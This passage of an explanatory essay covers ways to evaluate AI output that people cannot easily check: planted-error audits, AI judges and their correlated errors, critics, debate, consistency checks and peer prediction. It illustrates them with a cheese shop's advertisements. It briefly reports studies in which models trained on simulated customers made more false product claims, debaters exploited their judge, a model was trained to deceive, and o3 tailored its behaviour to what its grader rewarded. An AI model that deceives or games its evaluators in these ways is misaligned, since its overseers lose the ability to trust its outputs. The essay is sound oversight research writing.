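Disagreement that remains may reflect real differences between groups of users. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate AI answers on gender-related topics. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. When the researchers trained models on the toxicity ratings, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using only the majority's view, though having more ratings to learn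 from may also have helped.

Ratings also varied a lot within each group, so a group average can hide as much disagreement as an overall one. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges that when three judges split 2–1, one of them may simply have misread the text.

Averaging does the most harm when judges split along a line that matters to the client and the same split recurs with new judges. Suppose 80% of the shop's customers like "bonfire" and the other 20%, mostly older regulars, find it off-putting. A random panel of five would include none of that 20% about a third of the time. Even a large panel would give a good average score, so the shop would discover the problem only if it looked at the regulars' scores separately. It could then send them a different advertisement.

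### Planting errors to see what reviewers miss

None of these methods shows how many flaws the reviewers overlook. To find out, the shop's manager could slip 40 false claims into advertisements awaiting approval, keep a list, and remove every one before publication. If reviewers catch 12, their detection rate is about 30%, though with only 40 planted claims the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 45%. If the same reviewers found six genuine errors in 1,000 advertisements, the actual number of errors is probably closer to 20.

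The detection rate also determines how large an audit has to be. If a share p of items has a flaw and a reviewer spots it with probability d, each item reveals a flaw with probability pd. The chance that n items reveal nothing is (1 − pd)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of items needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one case:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pd)

| Flaw rate | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who spots 30% | Reviewer who spots 10% |
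|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 199 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 998 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,985 | 29,956 |

If a reviewer who spots only 30% of flaws reads 299 advertisements and finds nothing wrong, the audit rules out only flaw rates above about 3.3%. A manager who forgot about the detection rate might wrongly conclude that fewer than 1% of the advertisements are flawed.

A second reviewer doesn't reduce the total reading this search takes. Two independent reviewers who each spot 30% will together spot 51%, so the audit needs 586 advertisements instead of 998. But reading each of those twice takes 1,172 readings, so a single reviewer could get through all 998 in less time.

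The formula assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch every flawed item. If nobody on the staff could recognise a certain kind of error, d is zero for that error and no audit is large enough to find it. Planted errors therefore have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who catches every misspelt "Gouda" may still miss the claim about Wisconsin. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than usual, which would make the measured detection rate too high.

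A rate of 30% is plausible, since reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiment did little better on the trained models' wrong answers to reading questions. No one seems to have published a study measuring how many planted errors ordinary reviewers miss in advertising copy or personal advice.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested AI judges this way by altering answers to 300 medical cases and rescoring them with the usual kind of rubric. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the rubric barely detected either error. Mentioning a relevant item without explaining it added 7.3 points. This test needed no training, and a developer could run it before using a rubric as a reward.

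Gunjal and colleagues also asked AI judges to tell answers approved by medical practitioners from deliberately altered versions. Judges of every size did better with a rubric, and small models improved the most. Anthropic's stress test similarly starts from known failures, reusing conversations in which earlier models were sycophantic.

When planting errors is impractical, two reviewers can check the work separately and compare their lists to estimate how many errors both missed. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Spangher and colleagues used a version of it to estimate how much their written criteria had missed, based on how many of the latest suggestions were new. The estimate will be too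 low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle errors, because their lists will then overlap more.

### Waiting for the result

Some work that is hard to judge today will be easier to judge in six months. A chatbot that advised someone to take a job could ask later how it was going. But people who reply may differ from those who don't. If 200 out of 1,000 reply and 150 of them are happy, the success rate looks like 75%, but the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

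A forecast is easier to score. Before the shop runs a test, its copywriter might say there is an 80% chance that the "bonfire" version will outsell the plain one. The standard measure, called the Brier score, is

score = (forecast − outcome)²

A copywriter's forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One score is little evidence of skill, but a copywriter whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time will average 0.16, while one who always says 50% will score 0.25. After enough forecasts, an agency would know whose taste to trust on campaigns too small to test. The method works only for questions with a clear result and a date, so it can't score a forecast that a brand will "feel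 more premium".

Outcomes also have causes besides the quality of the work. *JudgmentBench* avoided using court results to grade legal briefs, because bad facts or clearly favourable law can decide a case regardless of how good the brief is. Similarly, sales of Gouda may rise after a new advertisement only because it is December. A shop with enough customers can measure the advertisement's effect with a randomised test, but a lawyer can't file two briefs in the same case to see which wins.

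The choice of outcome may also affect which work is rated best. Spangher and colleagues found that the features of academic papers that predicted citations agreed only weakly with those that predicted prizes. Similarly, an advertisement that brings in many first orders may not bring in many repeat orders.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained small models to write sales pitches for electronics, using AI-simulated customers' choices between pitches as feedback. One model beat its earlier version in about 56% of comparisons, and real people preferred its new pitches in 520 of 925 choices. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product also rose, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about one more in every 300. Another model's rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% although its pitches sold almost no better, so the false claims may not have been what persuaded customers. Neither the simulated customers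 nor the real ones received a product, so nobody could return one that didn't match its description.

Returns and repeat orders would catch some of those claims, but they take time. If the shop waits a year to see which customers come back, it will probably have replaced the model it was evaluating. Counting only first-month returns is faster, but it reveals only the flaws that customers notice quickly.

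## Can AI systems help people judge work they cannot check?

A cheese shop owner who can't wait a year to see whether customers reorder could have a second AI system check the advertisements the first one wrote. This helps only if the second system catches faults that both the first system and the owner would miss.

### What AI judges respond to besides quality

Zheng and colleagues found that AI judges tended to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they had written themselves. Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because a developer can run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a changed verdict as a tie.

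A judge's preference for its own style is harder to remove because it extends to other models that resemble the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between the score a judge gave a model and how similar that model's answers were to the judge's own. Some of this correlation remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

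Scores for single answers are also unreliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings from 12 judges changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. Consistency alone wouldn't make the scores accurate, since GPT's high marks for Heilig's nonsense would be just as wrong if they never varied. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites studies in which judges missed important edits and accepted claims that the cited passage didn't support.

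Developers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its ratings with people's. This works poorly where people have good reasons to disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that when developers merge several ratings into one "correct" label, as is usual, they could select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods.

### How many human verdicts can a judge replace?

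Suppose an AI judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. It gives full marks to a model that makes the same 20 mistakes, and 80% to a model that gets everything right. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can rank a better model below a worse one in this way. It also shows that a judge whose verdicts are right 85% of the time can still misstate a model's score by as much as 15 points.

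A small sample of human verdicts can correct the judge's average:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all items + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

If an AI judge passes 91% of 10,000 advertisements, the client can check it by reading 250 of them at random. If the client accepts 78% of that sample and the judge accepted 90%, the judge's pass rate was 12 points too high on the sample, so the corrected rate for all the advertisements is 91 − 12, or 79%. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by more than half. To match the precision of 250 human verdicts without the judge, the client would still have to read at least 125 advertisements, and the reduction in their experiments was usually smaller.

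This method can use the client's own careful verdict as the standard, so it doesn't need an answer key. But the corrected rate will also leave out anything the client misses in the sample.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model can judge responses without human help when the questions have known answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and experts marked 1,200 responses to these and some older questions. GPT-4o then chose the correct response from pairs, using its own answer as a reference. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 on questions it could answer correctly and 0.16 on those it couldn't. Giving it expert-written references restored much of the lost agreement, and a small model with these references could judge better than GPT-4o without them.

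The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict, and these are probably the most similar to loosely judged work. For such work, a reference answer can even do harm. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a judge to check news summaries for errors. Showing it the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a good reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

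The shop should therefore show an AI judge its postage terms and the cheesemaker's notes, but probably not last year's best advertisement. It doesn't need to supply everything, because in one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, using only the most relevant 11% of the source caught nearly as many errors as using all of it.

### Nine judges with about two votes

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes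 coincided, even when they came from different companies.

Majority votes are less accurate as a result. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel contains. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of c, the panel is worth

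effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × c]

Nine AI judges from seven model families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more such judges could raise that to at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

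Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and the test deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings. Human annotators' errors also overlapped, but less, with the same measure giving 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

Rubrics don't stop AI judges from making the same mistakes as each other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated another judge's mistakes about medical answers in 56% of their verdicts, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

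A client might hope to avoid shared errors by choosing judges from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this achieves little. If two judges wrongly accept shares e₁ and e₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation c, the share that both accept is

e₁e₂ + c × √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

Suppose each of two judges accepts 30% of false claims and the correlation c between their errors is 0.25. About 14% of false claims would then be accepted by both. Removing the correlation would reduce this to 9%, but lowering each judge's rate to 20% would reduce it to 8% with the correlation unchanged.

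In one of their tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the share of falsehoods that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, that share rose slightly. Calling the cheesemaker would probably help the shop more than adding a third AI judge, because he has information that the models lack.

### A second model as critic

A critic can point to a possible fault and leave the client to decide whether it is real, so its own verdict doesn't have to be reliable. This works well for hidden flaws, which the client can recognize once they are pointed out.

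*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. One model proposed a solution, a second accepted or disputed it with reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions that the first model defended without a critic.

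The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7–16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7–10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit with less computation.

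In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Judges also checked the solution much less often after reading the critic's comments, which they treated as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The judges were all AI systems, but Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems.

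Criticism can also make work worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using reports from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. The share rose to 87% when they told the model to revise without any criticism, and to 90% when they gave it an accurate list of failures. The researchers could detect the harm because a program could check these requirements.

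Criticism of copy or art works only if the client can confirm it. A client who is told that a claim about Wisconsin has no source can look for one, and a client who is told that a painted staircase leads nowhere can see it at once. If the critic calls the final line sentimental, the client can only reread it and decide whether to agree.

A persuasive critic may also convince clients of faults that don't exist. A researcher could measure this by mixing invented criticisms of sound drafts with genuine criticisms of flawed ones. If clients accepted both equally often, the critic would be changing their minds without helping them find flaws.

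### Two models argue before a human judge

In a debate, two equally capable models defend opposing answers and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a capable opponent would make a false answer harder to defend than a true one. The debaters could also narrow a long argument to one small point that the judge can settle. The theoretical paper *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent's social science project, which even an expert would struggle to judge as a whole.

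Two experiments with human judges compared AI debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one of two answers, right or wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments as topics, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

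| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped judges in both studies, but a single adviser did not. In Carro and colleagues' study, individual judges' final accuracy was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. About half of the study's judges started with a mistaken view of the general topic, so part of the gain probably came from correcting misconceptions. Among sceptics in the COVID-19 study, the advantage of debate over a single adviser could have been due to chance.

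AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance. When similar judges discussed a question as a group, lone dissenters abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Carro and colleagues also cite mixed results from training. One study found that debate reduced reward hacking, but in another the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

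The COVID-19 claims were contested, but experts had already checked them against scientific papers. An argument about taste is different because both sides may be honest and neither has to be wrong. Two models could debate whether "bonfire" suits the Gouda advertisement, and the shop might understand its options better afterwards, but the winning model might only have argued better.

How much debate helps also depends on what the debaters know. Elasky and colleagues note that it has helped most when debaters could quote evidence the judge hadn't seen, and less when the judge had the same text. Two models debating a user's quarrel with a partner would both have only the user's account. A factual claim in an advertisement is a better subject if the debaters can look up the evidence.

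### Looking for contradictions

Consistency tests look for errors by checking whether a system's answers to related questions contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed them for questions whose right answer nobody knows, such as which side has the advantage in a difficult chess position.

Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the error can be detected without knowing which statement is true. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The test detects those six shared errors. It misses the other four, because a model that confidently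 accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is as consistent as a model that answers correctly.

The researchers ran this test on 15 models, using questions with known answers so they could count the errors it missed. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but contradictions alone could prove only that at least 11% were. After adjusting for models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers. Models trained to answer such pairs consistently would contradict themselves less often but could still be wrong just as often.

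This kind of test would suit advice about a quarrel between partners. A researcher could describe the same events twice, once as each partner, and ask the chatbot who was mainly to blame. If it sided with the narrator both times, at least one answer would be wrong, whatever really happened. If it blamed the same partner both times, it would pass the test but might still be wrong.

To check copy, the researcher could ask separately whether Gouda and cheddar are each Wisconsin's favourite cheese, since two yes answers would contradict each other. For art, if a judge prefers the first harbour painting to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, there is good reason to distrust its ranking. But a judge with consistent preferences could still have poor taste, or just different taste from the client's.

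### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

*Peer prediction* rewards an answer for helping to predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it from economics. Several models answer the same question. Another model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely the second model's answer is, first without seeing the first model's answer and then after reading it. The first model scores

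log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer)

Suppose the weak model initially assigns a 20% probability to the second model's answer. If the first model's answer raises that probability to 60%, it scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 10%, it scores about −0.7. The process then repeats with the models in other roles.

Honest answers should help predict one another because they reflect the same world. Qiu and colleagues prove that no model gains by lying when the others are honest and everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. In a large and varied enough group, this is approximately true even when their beliefs differ.

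Researchers tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics to law, and used the known answers only to check the results. They trained a small model to deceive, then recovered most of its lost accuracy by training it on peer-prediction scores from a model about a sixtieth of its size. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5–20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the model judging it.

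The proof covers the case where one model lies and the others are honest, and it doesn't rule out collusion. The scoring model may also reward shared mistakes. If two models have learned the same false statistic about Gouda, each one's answer helps to predict the other's.

For fiction, the method would give little credit for an idea that appears in no other story, however good it was. An unusual habit that several models share, such as naming characters Elias, could score well if the scoring model didn't already predict it. The method seems better suited to advice that depends on facts, where several models can draw on different evidence about the same situation. Economists have also designed versions for subjective questions, such as Drazen Prelec's from 2004. These can encourage reviewers to report their real opinions of a painting, but they don't show whose opinion is best.

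### Training on easier tasks

Developers could also avoid judging the hardest work during training. They would train a model on tasks people can mark, such as short factual summaries, and hope that the honesty and care it learned would carry over to tasks people can't mark. Training GPT-4o on bad car advice affected its behaviour on other subjects, so good habits may spread too. Elasky and colleagues also cite experiments in which training on a weaker model's labels brought out abilities in a stronger one.

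A model can get full marks on easy tasks either because it has learned to be accurate or because it has learned to give whatever answer the marker will accept. If the marker is always right, both lead to the same answers. They lead to different answers only on harder tasks where the marker makes mistakes, and there nobody can tell which answers are wrong. It is plausible that a model would learn to satisfy the marker, since OpenAI's o3 behaved differently depending on what it believed its grader rewarded.

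Skill at judging doesn't always carry over to new material either. GPT-4o judged well on finance questions it could answer and badly on the rest. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. It scored up to 0.82 (0.5 is chance) on the kinds of claims it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar sets. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who read a debate on one question did slightly better on a related question, but the improvement could easily have been due to chance.

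Researchers can simulate supervising work that nobody can check by using tasks that experts can check. Non-experts train or supervise a model with AI help, without seeing the experts' answers, and the researchers then use those answers to measure how well the model did. Good results would be encouraging, especially if they held across several subjects. However, they might not carry over to the tasks that worry people most, which even experts cannot check.

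A shop could run a small version of this experiment by training a model on product facts the shop can verify, then testing it on claims that only the cheesemaker can check. Much advice couldn't be tested this way because the result needed to check it would never come. For the style of an advertisement or a painting, researchers would have no hidden answer to compare against, only more people's preferences.
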